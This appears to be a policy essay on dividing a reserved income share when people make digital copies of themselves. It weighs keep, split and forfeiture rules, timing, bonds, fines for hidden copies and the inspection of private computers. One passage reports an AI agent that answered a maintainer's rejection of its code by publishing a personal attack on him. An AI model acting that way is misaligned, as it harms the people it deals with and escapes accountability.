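*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) gives a broader reason not to grant every digital mind the full set of human rights unchanged. It argues that AI systems could one day count as persons, with valid claims on society, even if they felt nothing. But such persons could split into any number of duplicates and merge again, so principles designed for beings who cannot do this may not suit them. This supports adjusting the rights of copies without denying that they are persons.

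Another participant in the thread asks whether an emulation that thinks ten times as fast should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year government would feel like forty years to it. In *The Age of Em*, a detailed forecast of a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects that giving each emulation one vote would work badly, but that weighting votes by speed might be feasible with intrusive monitoring. Weighting by speed would also let people buy votes by paying for faster hardware, as someone in the thread points out. Counting one vote per line avoids this but gives a very fast copy little say over what will feel to it like a lifetime.

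Income is harder to divide, because people need a certain amount of it to live. A participant in *Ideas wanted* asks what would happen to someone who made 100 clones, since a hundredth of a guaranteed minimum might be too little to survive on. In the running example, Maria would not survive, because she needs 120 units and gets 10. Each copy also gets 10 but needs only 1.

### Copies of copies and family branches

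An equal split has another flaw when copies make copies. Suppose Maria makes one copy, and each of them gets 500 units a year. The copy then makes 98 more. If the line divides its share equally, all 100 members get 10 units each, so Maria loses 490 units a year because of someone else's decision. The rule still protects other families from dilution, but it doesn't protect Maria from copies made by others in her line.

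The proof about lines also applies to the branches inside them. The copy neither gains nor loses by dividing only if its branch as a whole still receives 500. Maria would then keep her 500, and the 99 members of the copy's branch would have about 5 each.

The forum proposal works like this, since each person divides only their own voting power. But taken literally, it makes each copy's share depend heavily on the order of copying. If Maria makes 99 copies one after another and gives each half of what she has left, the first gets 500, the second gets 250, and Maria and the last copy end up with almost nothing. A workable version would let her set the portions in advance, or would treat copies she makes under a single plan as one batch.

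Inheritance law has long used a similar method, division *per stirpes*, or by family branch. Suppose a woman who had two children leaves 1,000 units. Her son is alive, but her daughter has died, leaving four children. The son gets 500, and the four grandchildren split their mother's 500, getting 125 each. If the estate were divided equally among the five heirs, each would get 200, and the son would get 300 less because his sister had a large family. Division by branch prevents that, just as a neutral rule prevents Maria's copying from reducing her neighbours' shares.

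A legal column in The Escapist about perfect duplicates of people reaches much the same result. It suggests treating the original and the duplicate as one person when somebody leaves them money, then dividing the money between them. It also suggests, borrowing from divorce law, that the two divide their property equally and that whoever keeps the old job pay the other "clone alimony" until the other finds work that pays as well.

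But a family branch does not divide its portion while the person at its head is alive. If the daughter had outlived her mother, she would have taken the whole 500, and her four children would have received nothing directly. So a strict analogy supports the keep rule during the original's lifetime and the split rule among the copies afterwards. Leaving the whole portion with the parent is tolerable in families because parents have to support young children anyway. It would be tolerable for copies only if the original had a similar duty to them. If the reserve is for living biological humans, the copies may have nothing to divide after the original dies.

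### When lower living costs make a split tolerable

Under the split rule with equal shares, the human can end up with too little to live on, however little her copies need. Maria needs 120 units, so her share of 1,000 units can support a line of at most eight members, including her, who get 125 each. With nine members, each gets about 111, which is too little for Maria. This holds whether a copy needs 1 unit or a thousandth of a unit, because the human falls below subsistence first.

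Low running costs help only if the line divides its income according to need. If the share is *s*, the original needs *h*, and each copy needs *d*, the line can support up to (*s* − *h*)/*d* copies. In the table, *h* is 120.

| Size of the share | Copies supported if each costs 120 | If each costs 12 | If each costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 240 | 1 | 10 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 73 | 880 |
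| 10,000 | 82 | 823 | 9,880 |

The size of the share matters as much as the amount of resources each copy needs. A reserve that gives each human only a bare living leaves nothing to divide, however little the copies need. A split is tolerable if the reserve is generous, the copies need little and the line covers basic needs first. In Maria's case, the basic needs of all 100 members come to 219 units, which leaves 781 to share. If the members divide that equally, Maria gets about 128 units in total and each copy about 9.

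These conditions could fail quickly. Maria's share is too small for a line of 1,024 minds, but a single mind could reach that number in ten doublings. This would take about 28 hours at the copying speeds assumed earlier for a one-petabyte emulation. A split by need therefore requires a limit on the number of copies, such as the reproductive permits that Shulman and Bostrom mention. The formula suggests where to set the limit, though it could safely be higher for a line whose copies earned their own living.

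A copy that fell below subsistence could also slow down instead of dying, as a human would. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. If running at human speed costs 1 unit a year and a copy has only a hundredth of a unit to spend each year, it could run at a hundredth of human speed and experience between three and four days each year. That is much better than death, but the copy would miss most of its friends' lives and would depend on the society around it remaining stable for a very long time.

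Other welfare schemes could undo the split. Hanson discusses this in *Em Redistribution*, a forecast rather than a proposal. He argues that people today mostly worry about differences in average individual income between families, and rarely take money from large families to give to small ones. He therefore expects a society of emulations to redistribute between clans (a clan is all the emulations of one human) according to their average incomes, while each clan deals with its own internal inequality.

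This would be the wrong measure for the reserve. After an equal split, Maria's line averages 10 units each from the pool, and everyone else gets 1,000. Fully equalizing the averages would give all 1,099 individuals about 910 each, the same result as counting per head. Hanson sees a similar effect on a larger scale, where a few very successful humans would have enormous clans whose members lived near subsistence. Transfers based on individual income would then take from the descendants of less successful humans and give to the descendants of more successful ones. To avoid this, a reserve has to fix each line's total, regardless of its average.

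Hanson also notes that if a welfare system took into account the lower living costs of emulations, it might encourage or even require people on benefits to become emulations. A reserve that divided its money by need could come under the same pressure, since supporting Maria costs as much as supporting 120 of her copies. The reserve would have to put its guarantee to the biological original ahead of saving money this way.

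### Keeping the share and supporting the copies

The keep rule avoids most of this arithmetic. Maria has her 1,000 units whatever her copies do, and the administrators do not have to count the copies. The obvious objection is that the copies get nothing, even though they may have all of Maria's memories as well as needs of their own.

Defenders of the rule can reply that copies would have jobs. Hanson expects people to create emulations mainly to fill jobs that produce a few times what the hardware costs. Wages would be low, typically within about a factor of four of running costs, but a copy with a job could support itself. A share for each copy would then be unnecessary as well as unaffordable.

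The reply holds only as long as the copies have jobs. Hanson also thinks that minds become less adaptable with experience, so that after a few centuries of subjective time an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones. He expects a typical working emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a human. At that speed, 300 years pass in less than four months, so Maria's copies could be too old to find work within four months of being made, while she went on drawing her full share for decades. Running more slowly would make their retirement cheap, but someone would still have to pay for it.

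A bond like the one Shulman and Bostrom suggest for parents would address this directly. Suppose a copy needs 1 unit a year and a safe fund earns 2% a year after inflation. A bond of 50 units would support the copy indefinitely. If Maria lives on 120 units a year and saves the other 880, she can fund one copy in about three weeks, but 99 copies would need 4,950 units and take her nearly six years. Each additional copy costs her the same 50 units, which she has to save before the copy exists.

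The main drawback is that bonds favour people who already have savings. A rich person could easily post 4,950 units, while someone who spends their whole share on medical care could never make a copy. The estimate could also be badly wrong if computing became more expensive or the fund performed poorly. Administrators could instead deduct 1 unit a year from Maria's share for each copy, which would let people without savings copy themselves. Maria would then receive 901 units and the copies 99 between them. But this would be less secure, because the copies would lose their support if Maria's share ended at her death.

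The yearly deduction makes the keep rule very similar to a split by need. Under both, the line receives 1,000 units, of which 120 cover Maria's basic needs and 99 cover those of the copies. The rules differ only in who gets the other 781. Someone who sees the copies as new people Maria chose to create will probably let her have them all, while someone who thinks the copies are as much Maria as she is will want to divide them.

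A line account would let the members settle this for themselves. In *Copy Rights*, Sandberg (2001) imagined several legal systems of this kind for a fictional universe. In one, a person and their copy form a sort of corporation in which they have equal say over shared property, and they can dissolve it by ordinary legal means if they part ways. In another, only the collective has rights. It owns everything and goes to court if one member robs a bank, and illegally erasing a copy is only vandalism. The Escapist also favors letting the original and the duplicate agree on a solution, with the law supplying a default if they cannot.

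This would appeal to administrators because they would make one payment to each line and leave the difficult questions alone. The members may well agree at first, since they begin with the same values and the same memory of what Maria intended. But if they later disagree and each member has one vote on how to use the account, the 99 copies can outvote Maria and leave her with nothing. If Maria controls the account, she can do the same to them. In the system where only the collective has rights, a mistreated copy could not complain to a court.

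So a line account would need some protection for each member. The simplest would be to pay everyone's basic living costs first and let the agreement cover only the surplus. Members would also need a way to leave with their portion. Leaving should not entitle them to a new share, because lines would then split up to collect more.

### Losing the share

Nobody in this literature argues at length for taking away the original's share and giving it to no one in the line. The nearest proposal is a comment in *Ideas wanted* suggesting that anyone who makes an illegal clone of themselves would lose all their property and legal rights to the clone. The commenter hoped that this would deter people from copying themselves and would also protect the clone from being enslaved.

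The line's total is the same as under the keep rule, but the 1,000 units go to the copy instead of Maria. Whether this deters her from copying depends on whether she cares more about herself than about the copy. Another participant replied that an emulation would have no reason to care more about itself, because neither of the two resulting minds is more the original than the other. A biological human has a better reason, because she would still be alive and would have nothing to live on. But the outcome would be perverse, because the copy would have a thousand times what it needs, drawn from a reserve for biological humans, while the only biological human in the line would be destitute.

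The plain lose rule has a different problem, because its penalty is the same for one copy as for a thousand. Maria loses 1,000 units a year when she makes her first copy, and no more for later ones. Suppose that each copy gives her the 9 units a year it earns beyond what it needs to run. With one copy she is 991 units a year worse off. With 112 copies she has made up the loss, and with 1,000 she is 8,000 units a year ahead. The rule would therefore deter someone who wanted a single copy to finish a book or keep a relative company, but have little effect on someone who planned to make a workforce.

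Defenders of complete forfeiture can argue that the first copy is the right one to deter, because once it exists, it can make others without asking Maria, and they can make more. Complete forfeiture is also simple to administer, since officials only have to prove that one copy exists and don't have to count the rest. These advantages would matter most if a single copy were very likely to lead to thousands. But forfeiture does little to deter people who expect to earn far more from copying than the share is worth.

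The money that Maria forfeits also does very little good. Each of her 999 neighbours gains about 1 unit a year, and her copies lose income that could have supported them. In a smaller pool the neighbours would gain more, but that is not obviously better. If ten people had 1,000 units each and one forfeited, the others would gain about 111 each, which might tempt them to accuse one another of copying.

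A graduated penalty would be less crude. The administrators could deduct 100 units for each copy, a tenth of Maria's share. But ten copies would use up the share, and the eleventh would again carry no penalty.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (2019) suggests another form of graduation. It compares ways of paying the operators who contribute computing power to a blockchain. Paying in proportion to each operator's power rewards neither splitting nor merging, while paying in proportion to the square of that power discourages splitting. Under the square rule, if two equal operators share a reward and one splits into two halves, those halves together receive a third of the reward instead of half.

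If each member of Maria's line held an equal fraction of one claim, applying the squared formula to the reserve would give a line of two about 500 units in total and a line of 100 about 10. Every copy would reduce the line's total, but the second member would reduce it by 500 units and the hundredth by only about a tenth of a unit, so a line that already had many members would lose little by adding more.

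Both the squared formula and the lose rule would also reward a line for becoming smaller again. If copies can merge, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suppose artificial persons could, a line might spend most of the year as 100 minds, then merge into one before collecting its payment. If copies cannot merge, Maria would have an incentive to delete them, unless the loss of the reserved share were permanent.

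Any penalty taken only from the reserved share has the same limit. Maria can lose at most 1,000 units a year. Once she has lost them all, only a measure outside the reserve, such as a fine, a bond or a cap on hardware, can penalize her for making another copy.

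## When the share changes

Under the split and lose rules, Maria receives less from the pool once she copies herself, so the administrators need to know when to start paying her less. Under the keep rule, they still need a date by which she must post a bond or start paying for her copies. Copies could appear and disappear between one payment and the next, a problem that ordinary welfare schemes rarely have with children.

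Nobody has proposed a timetable for changing a reserved share. The closest material is a forum discussion about votes, some fictional laws in a role-playing game, and real rules on dividends and welfare. Applying them to a reserve is new, and so are the calculations.

### From the scan to the next payment

The earliest point at which the share could change is the scan. Scanning would probably need a clinic and expensive equipment, so it would be easy to prove. But a stored scan uses nothing from the pool, and one scan can produce any number of copies. If only scans counted, Maria could accept a single reduction and then run the file as a thousand copies. The scan is therefore a good time for registration and bonds, as suggested earlier, but not for cutting income.

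A new claimant first appears when the file runs. *Forking*, a background text for the game Eclipse Phase, describes laws that use this moment. Its fictional narrator, Skinwalker, says the major governments require people to register a copy as soon as it starts, and some put locks on the hardware to enforce this. A builder could get around such a law by starting the program without Maria's memories and loading them a minute later. The test proposed earlier would not count this program as a copy, because it compares the program with the person as both were when the program first ran. Officials would have to treat the loading as a first run too.

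A rule based on the first run also makes no allowance for brief tests. The reserve could ignore any copy that ran for less than 30 days, but Maria could then end a copy on its 29th day and start another from the same file. Thirteen copies in a row would fill the year, and none would count. The administrators could prevent this by adding up the running time of the whole line, but each copy would still face a deadline after which keeping it would count against Maria's share. Thirty days is also a long time for a fast copy. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson expects to be typical, the copy would live through 82 years in that time.

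Measuring divergence might seem better than counting days. In *Ideas wanted*, one participant suggests giving copies the vote only after a moderate period, so that they have diverged from their originals. The thread's best argument for waiting is that it would stop people from copying themselves just before an election and merging just after it. Another participant compares the delay to childhood, since parents can teach their children values but the children can't vote for 18 years. A copy running a thousand times faster than a human would live through 18 years in less than a week.

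A participant in the thread also objects that a required percentage of divergence would be too easy to hack, but doesn't explain how. A copy that would gain a vote or an income by crossing the threshold can memorise a million random digits and learn the accordion while keeping all its political opinions and its loyalty to the original. If crossing it brings a penalty, the copy can erase each day's memories at night to stay below it. Another participant warns that designers could make emulations that don't diverge, and that evolutionary pressure would favour these.

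Many of Skinwalker's fictional governments set such a threshold, holding that a copy is no longer the same person once it differs from the original by more than 0.1%. Some then force the copy to merge with the original, some delete it, and others recognise it as a separate person. Nobody knows what 0.1% of a mind would be. If every memory counted equally, the random digits could outweigh a religious conversion. If officials gave more weight to important beliefs, they would be deciding which opinions make someone a new voter. A participant in the thread objects to a similar idea, arguing that if a government dictates how copies must differ so that they vote differently, it might as well set the policy itself.

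Divergence is even less suitable for income, because a copy needs electricity from its first second, before it has diverged at all.

The last possibility is to wait for the next payment date, as companies do with dividends. *ex dividend dates*, an official US guide for investors, gives the example of a company that declares a dividend on March 2, 2026 and pays it on March 17. The money goes to the shareholders on the company's books on March 16, the record date. That is also the ex-dividend date, so anyone who sells shares on or after that day still gets the dividend on them.

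A reserve could likewise count the members of each line on one day a year, such as March 16. This would be cheap, and it would settle many disputes, since a copy made on March 17 would have no claim to that year's money. But people could change their numbers just before the count. Under per-head counting, they would make more copies, as in the election example. Under the split rule, Maria would want to be the only member of her line on March 16, so she might pause or delete her copies and start them again the next morning.

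Merging the copies would be kinder, but it may not be possible for a long time. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expects merging to require a much better understanding of how brains are organised than copying does. Merging a copy with a biological original would be harder still, because somebody would have to write the copy's memories into a living brain.

### Splitting by running time

The administrators can avoid relying on a single day by treating the share as income that builds up daily. A share of 1,000 units a year is 2.74 units a day, which they can divide equally among the members of the line running that day. If *c* copies run for a fraction *f* of the year, the copies receive 1,000 × *f* × *c*/(*c* + 1) units between them, and the original gets the rest.

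Suppose Maria runs three copies for 30 days. The share for those days is about 82 units, so Maria and her copies get about 20.5 each. The copies take about 62 units in total, and Maria ends the year with about 938. Under the lose rule, she would lose all 1,000 units for running the same copies that month.

The table lists what Maria receives for the year under three methods. The second column shows her share divided by the number of members in the line on the payment date.

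| Copies and when they run | Count on payment date | Split by running time | Lose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, for 30 days before the payment date | 1,000 | 938 | 0 |
| Three, for 30 days including the payment date | 250 | 938 | 0 |
| One, all year | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 99, every day except the payment date | 1,000 | 13 | 0 |
| 99, on the payment date only | 10 | 997 | 0 |

A single count can be too high or too low by almost the entire share. Measuring running time instead removes the reward for hiding copies on one particular day. The line still receives 1,000 units whatever it does.

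The administrators could instead add up all the days that members of the line lived during the year and pay the same amount for each day. In the 30-day example, Maria lived 365 days and the copies lived 90 between them, so she would get 802 units and they would get 198. But she would then lose money for months when she had no copies. Dividing each day's income separately is fairer, because copying in December then doesn't affect what she received for January.

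Either method needs a log of when each copy starts and stops. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of their copying history anyway.

An equal split would be generous to the copies. Each gets 20.5 units but needs less than a tenth of a unit for the month, and the rest could keep it running at human speed for about another twenty years. But if Maria inherits what her copies don't spend, she can end them after a month and get back nearly all of the 62 units. The leftover money should therefore stay in each copy's name and pay for it to keep running.

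### Short-lived copies and fast copies

Hanson expects short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work in a society of emulations. A worker would make a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur would end or retire by the close of that day. He estimates this would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the worker would learn nothing from the spur's tasks.

If Maria made one spur to answer her email for an afternoon, she would lose 1,000 units under the lose rule. If she split her share by running time instead, she would lose less than half a unit to a spur that ran for eight hours. A spur running a thousand times faster than a human would finish the same eight hours of work in 29 seconds, and she would lose about 0.0005 units.

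Fast copies therefore get almost nothing under calendar time. The alternative is subjective time, the time a copy experiences. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same amount of experience, so the fast spur has experienced as long a working day as the slow one. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being a mind gains from a longer life.

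Dividing the reserve by subjective time could ruin the original. If a single copy ran all year at a thousand times human speed, it would take about 999 of the reserve's 1,000 units for that year and leave the original with about 1. Anyone who could pay for faster hardware could also claim a larger part of their line's income.

It seems best to divide the share by calendar time, because the reserve is there to support a human through the year. For the bond, subjective time seems better. If hardware cost is proportional to speed, and a copy at human speed costs 1 unit a year, then a year of experience costs 1 unit whether the copy lives it in twelve months or in nine hours. A bond for fifty years of experience would cost the same at any speed, apart from interest.

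Whether a spur dies when it ends is a separate question. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined copies that ran out of money and had to be "evicted" from their hardware. He thought many people would refuse that risk, but that others would consider it little worse than getting too drunk to remember a party. He expected evolution to favour the second group. *The Age of Em* similarly predicts that emulations will think of an ended spur as a part of themselves they chose not to remember.

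The blog Nintil (2016) replies that forgetting a party differs from ending a spur, because someone who forgets a party wakes up the next day and carries on, whereas a spur has experiences separate from its original's, and these stop for good. Hanson tried to connect the two cases with a third, in which the original sleeps in storage while the spur works. Nintil answers that this case still involves two minds, one of which ends.

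Nintil's objection seems right unless one already thinks that a person is a pattern shared by all their copies. Hanson may also be right about what emulations will come to believe, but emulations selected for not minding deletion could still lose something by being deleted. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind might have an especially strong claim to resources for living longer if it is mentally mature and could live for a long time, but would soon die without a subsidy. Many spurs would fit this description, yet a split by running time would give them the least.

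Cold Takes describes a possible law that would address this more directly. Each new digital person would start with a prepaid contract to keep them running for a long time if they wished, for example until 100 years after their biological original was born. Digital people could copy themselves only if they gave each copy a similar guarantee. If Maria is 40, a sixty-year contract for one copy at human speed would cost about 35 units, assuming running costs of 1 unit a year and a 2% return. If she made a new spur on each of 250 working days, their contracts would cost about 8,700 units in total, or about 87 if the spurs agreed to retire at a hundredth of human speed. Such a law would still let people make copies for short tasks, but each copy would decide whether to keep running afterwards.

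### Getting the share back

The lose rule gives Maria a financial reason to end her copies unless the loss is permanent. The split rule creates the same problem.

| Rule | What Maria gains each year by ending her only copy |
|---|---|
| Lose rule, if the share returns | 1,000 |
| Split by running time | 500 |
| Keep rule, with 1 unit a year deducted for the copy | 1 |
| Keep rule, with a bond she can't recover | 0 |

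Taking the share away permanently would remove this incentive, but people would lose a lot for small mistakes. Suppose Maria, who is 25, asks a technician to run her scan for a minute to check that it works. If she would otherwise have drawn 1,000 units a year for sixty years, she loses 60,000 units because of that minute.

Bostrom and Shulman advise societies not to make too many specific permanent choices early. They are writing about the long-term future in general, but the advice seems sensible here too, because the first people to copy themselves will know the least about what copying involves.

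A fixed term would be better than either extreme. Under the lose rule, the share could return five years after the first run whether or not the copy was still running, so Maria would gain nothing by ending it early. Under the split rule, if a copy ended before the five years were up, its portion could go to the rest of the pool until then. To avoid penalising brief tests, the rule could ignore the first hour of running time in each line each year. That hour should be measured in subjective time, because a copy running at a thousand times human speed would get nearly six weeks of subjective time from an hour by the clock.

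The share could also return if the copy left the line and became independent, which would give Maria a reason to help her copy do so instead of deleting it. Skinwalker describes a fictional society on Titan where copies are dependents with civil rights and can apply for emancipation to become citizens in their own right. But Maria's copy would need a job or a bond to live on and, like any member who leaves a line, could not receive a new reserved share.

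It would be safer if no payment depended on how a copy ended, because officials could not easily tell whether the copy had chosen freely. The law that Cold Takes imagines would require a server's owner to stop running any digital person who asked. If such a request also restored the share, Maria's copy might make it for her sake, since it shares her aims and knows how much the money means to her, or she might press it to. In Skinwalker's world, people usually alter their copies' minds to make them accept deletion, and many copies still plead for their lives or run away.

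A voluntary merger is a better reason to restore the share, as long as the merged mind keeps the memories and aims of both. But the copy might agree to merge and later change its mind. Some of Skinwalker's fictional copies had been running for months or years before their originals turned up, and refused to merge with them.

### Collecting first and copying later

All these rules assume that the pool makes regular payments. Bostrom and Shulman's proposals include a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, which sounds more like an endowment (a one-time grant of property).

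One clear advantage of an endowment over a yearly income is that copying could not dilute it if every living human received one on the same day and nobody could claim later. But people cannot forfeit money they have already spent. At a 2% return, an endowment of 50,000 units provides the same 1,000 units a year as Maria's share. She could collect the endowment, give it to her sister and copy herself the next morning. To enforce the lose rule, the state would need a clawback, a legal power to recover money it has already paid. It would then have to pursue Maria for money she no longer had, or take it from a sister who had done nothing wrong.

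Vesting is one way to avoid this. Under a vesting scheme, someone gains an unconditional right to a benefit gradually, as employees often do with company shares. If Maria's 50,000 units vested evenly over twenty years and she copied herself after six, she would keep 15,000, and the other 35,000 would never have left the pool.

A related method is to give people property but forbid them to sell it for a while. The Social Security Administration's text of US welfare law describes stock in Alaska Native corporations that holders could not transfer for twenty years. The holders already owned the stock, so this differs from vesting. A similar restriction on Maria's endowment would leave the state something to recover if she made a copy during those twenty years.

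Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, has the opposite problem. Some people give their savings away to qualify for help with nursing home costs, so officials check the previous 60 months, called the look-back period, for such gifts. In an example from Texas Health and Human Services' *I-2000, Look-Back Period*, a man set up a trust six years before he applied, and the trust paid his nephew $50,000 four years before he applied. The payment counts because it falls within the look-back period, even though the trust is older. At the handbook's average price of care, $117.08 a day, he would be ineligible for about 427 days. By the same reasoning, a ten-year-old scan that somebody first ran last week would count as a recent copy.

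Unlike the lose rule's penalty, the Medicaid penalty grows with the size of the gift. Under a similar rule, if Maria's line had wrongly collected 500 units, the reserve could stop paying it for half a year. When such a penalty starts also matters. Medicaid Planning Assistance's *Medicaid Look-Back and the Penalty Divisor* explains that the Medicaid penalty generally begins when someone applies and officials refuse them because of the gift.

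Under Supplemental Security Income, a US benefit for disabled and elderly people with little money, the penalty starts in the month after the gift instead. In an example from the Social Security Administration, Mr. Jones gives something away in December 1999 and is ineligible from January to April 2000. By the time he applies in June, the penalty has run out. If the reserve's rules had the same flaw, Maria could copy herself the day after a yearly payment and wait out an eleven-month penalty before the next payment was due.

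A look-back would help with people who copied themselves before they first claimed from the reserve. For those who collected an endowment first and copied themselves later, officials would have to watch the years after the payment. Either way, people who know the time limit can wait it out, and waiting is easy for software. Maria could store her scan for five years and a day, or her copy could run at a millionth of human speed, so that five years would feel to it like less than three minutes.

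Local differences in the rules would offer another way to avoid them. Medicaid Planning Assistance's *Understand Medicaid’s Look-Back Period* lists California and New York as exceptions to the usual 60-month look-back period. A mind stored as a file could move to a place with a better rule more easily than an elderly patient can move to another state.

A yearly payment would therefore be much easier to adjust than an endowment. The main argument for an endowment is security. A future government with a digital majority could simply stop making yearly payments to humans, but it would have to seize an endowment. A trust could combine some of the advantages of both by holding 50,000 units in Maria's name and paying her only the yearly return. The administrators could then divide or suspend that income without recovering the capital.

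### Copies made before the rule

A legislature that adopted a rule today would have no human copies to exempt, but a later legislature might find thousands already running. Taking away an original's share because of a copy made before the rule would punish something that was legal at the time, and it could not deter copying that had already happened.

American welfare law usually avoids applying new rules to past transfers. The Social Security Administration's *SI 01150.010 Notifying Individuals About the Effect of Resource Transfers* (2025) explains that the penalty for giving assets away, which can last up to 36 months, covers only transfers made on or after December 14, 1999. The agency must also tell the public about the penalty. Texas Health and Human Services' *I-1100, Texas Administrative Code Rules* similarly applies stricter Medicaid rules to transfers made from February 8, 2006,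 when the federal law behind them was enacted. The vote-splitting proposal in *Ideas wanted* also applies only from "today".

For copying, the date of enactment would probably be too late. If copies doubled every 10,000 seconds, as in the earlier example, and there was enough hardware, one copy could become more than 130,000 in the two days before a parliamentary vote. The exemption should instead cover only copies that were running when the government first announced the bill.

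The legislature could also exempt earlier copying from penalties without giving every old copy a share, because refusing a new share doesn't punish anyone. If Maria's 99 copies each received one, her neighbours would lose just as much as if she had made the copies after the law passed. The split rule is harder to apply fairly, because it would cut Maria's income from 1,000 units to 10 for something she did legally. She has a good case for keeping her full share, and the general budget could support any old copies that can't support themselves.

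The exemption should apply to the minds that were running on the chosen date and not to their files. Otherwise anyone with a backup from before the law could make exempt copies indefinitely, and people would buy and sell old scans.

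## Copies made in secret, by force or by someone else

Anyone who bought an old scan could run it at home without telling anybody. If Maria's share depends on whether she has copied herself, officials must be able to find a copy and work out who made it. A copy is easier to hide than a child, because it needs only a suitable computer and electricity rather than food, doctors and schools, and its maker can delete it in seconds.

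Officials already have trouble tracing ordinary AI agents to their owners. DiResta describes an agent called MJ Rathbun in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*. The agent offered code to a popular charting project and, when a maintainer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it, published a personal attack on him. The human who had set up the agent stayed hidden and never had to answer for the attack. In Arbel and colleagues' household story, some of the agents had shut down months before the investigators arrived, and nobody would admit responsibility for the agent that had authorised the connection. Copies of Maria would be even harder to trace. Each would remember being her but might not know whether Maria, a thief or another copy had started it.

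### Inspecting private computers

Bostrom and Shulman say society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Their main concern is for the minds themselves, because someone could create, imprison, copy, abuse or kill one inside a computer without anyone outside noticing. They suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse. They also say that pirating software that contains a mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

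They also suggest limiting the intrusion by making the inspector a digital mind that has full access to the computer, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public, so everyone could check how it worked. Such an inspector could also report how many undeclared copies of Maria it had found, though Bostrom and Shulman weren't writing about a reserve.

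The privacy objection is that forgetting limits what the inspector can leak, but not what a government can tell it to look for. Bostrom and Shulman themselves mention minimum wage, gambling and drug laws as rules that might reach inside computers. DiResta points out that the US Social Security card once carried a notice that nobody should use it for identification, yet its number came to be used for taxes, banking and student loans. An inspector that started by counting copies could likewise be given other tasks. A copy also has more to lose from a search than a human householder does, because full access to its computer could include its thoughts.

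Inspection might not work. Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography could make some things easier to hide. Publishing the inspector's code doesn't prove that the same code is running on Maria's machine. A participant in *Ideas wanted* compares licensing copies to enforcing copyright, and argues that licensing would require the government to eliminate free software and open hardware. The participant also fears that a country that had to give every copy full rights would end up repressing a "huge illegal underworld of copies".

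Officials could inspect only large data centres and leave homes alone. They would find large workforces of copies this way, but might miss a single slow copy. On Hanson's estimate of running costs, a copy running at a thousandth of human speed would need about a thousandth of the processing power of a human-speed copy, but just as much storage.

### The price of hiding a copy

If inspectors will miss some copies, the penalty for hiding one has to be large enough to make up for the chance of escaping it. The calculations below are new and assume that inspectors have a one-in-five chance of finding an undeclared copy. If they find it, they apply the rule as if Maria had declared the copy, and add a fine *F*. The calculations also assume that Maria can pay the fine, cares only about her average result, and gets the same benefits from the copy whether or not she declares it.

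Under the lose rule, she loses 1,000 units if she declares the copy. If she hides it, she has a one-in-five chance of losing the 1,000 units plus a fine of *F*, so her expected loss is 0.2 × (1,000 + *F*). For her to lose no more by declaring than she would expect to lose by hiding, 1,000 + *F* must be at least 5,000, so the fine must be at least 4,000 units.

Under the split rule, suppose she has one copy and values its income at half her own. If she declares it, each gets 500, which is worth 500 + 250 = 750 to her. If she hides it, she has a four-in-five chance of keeping 1,000 and a one-in-five chance of ending up with 750 minus the fine, *F*. On average that is 950 − 0.2*F*, which equals the 750 from declaring when *F* is 1,000.

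In general, if declaring costs Maria *L* and the chance of detection is *p*, the fine must be at least *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The last column of the table assumes that she must post a bond of 50 units for the copy and would otherwise spend nothing on it.

| Chance of finding the copy | Fine under the lose rule | Fine under the split rule | Fine under the keep rule with a bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 250 | 50 |
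| 1 in 5 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 20 | 19,000 | 4,750 | 950 |
| 1 in 100 | 99,000 | 24,750 | 4,950 |

The 4,000 figure doesn't change if Maria hides the copy for many years. Suppose officials have a one-in-five chance of finding it each year and stop her payments permanently when they do. On average she collects four payments before then, and a single fine of 4,000 cancels them out. The split figure, however, depends on how much she cares about the copy. If she values its income as highly as her own, no fine is needed. If she doesn't care about it at all, the fine has to be 2,000.

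Under the lose rule, the fine may also be impossible to collect, because someone who lives on their reserved share has nothing left to pay 4,000 units with once they lose it. Under the split rule, Maria still gets 500 units a year and needs 120, so she could pay off a fine of 1,000 in under three years.

The copy may also report itself. Under the split rule, it gains 500 units a year by doing so, provided that the fine falls only on Maria. Under the lose rule, it gains nothing and Maria loses her share. A copy that shares her aims may keep quiet under either rule, and one without a connection to the outside world cannot report itself.

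### Stolen scans and forced copies

A thief might steal Maria's backup and run it. Under a strict lose rule, which ends her share as soon as a copy exists, anyone with the file could end her payments of 1,000 units a year by running it for a minute. The thief could also demand a ransom for not running it. With decades of payments at stake, Maria might pay a large sum, although the thief could keep the file and demand more.

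It would be worse to transfer the maker's property and rights to an illegal clone, as *Ideas wanted* proposes. If officials mistook Maria for the maker, a thief who controlled the clone would control everything she had owned. The split rule could also reward theft, since 99 stolen copies would receive 990 of her 1,000 units, which the thief could then take from them. Under the keep rule, a thief who runs her scan gets nothing from the pool.

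A strict rule would also discourage victims from going to the police. If Maria learned that a criminal was forcing her copy to work, reporting the crime would end her income. Yet she is the person most likely to help the copy, which would stay captive if she kept silent.

Coercion is harder to recognise than theft, because Maria may have walked into the clinic and signed the form after her abuser threatened her sister that morning. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let attackers experiment to find a mind's weaknesses, then exploit them in all its copies. An extortionist with one stolen copy could test a hundred threats on it and use the most effective one on Maria. A clinic should therefore at least interview her alone before scanning her, although that would not catch every threat.

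### Who has to prove what

American citizenship law offers a model for taking away a status only when someone has chosen to give it up. The U.S. Code's *Loss of nationality by native-born or naturalized citizen* lists acts, such as swearing allegiance to another country, that end a person's citizenship only if the person does them voluntarily and intends to give up US nationality.

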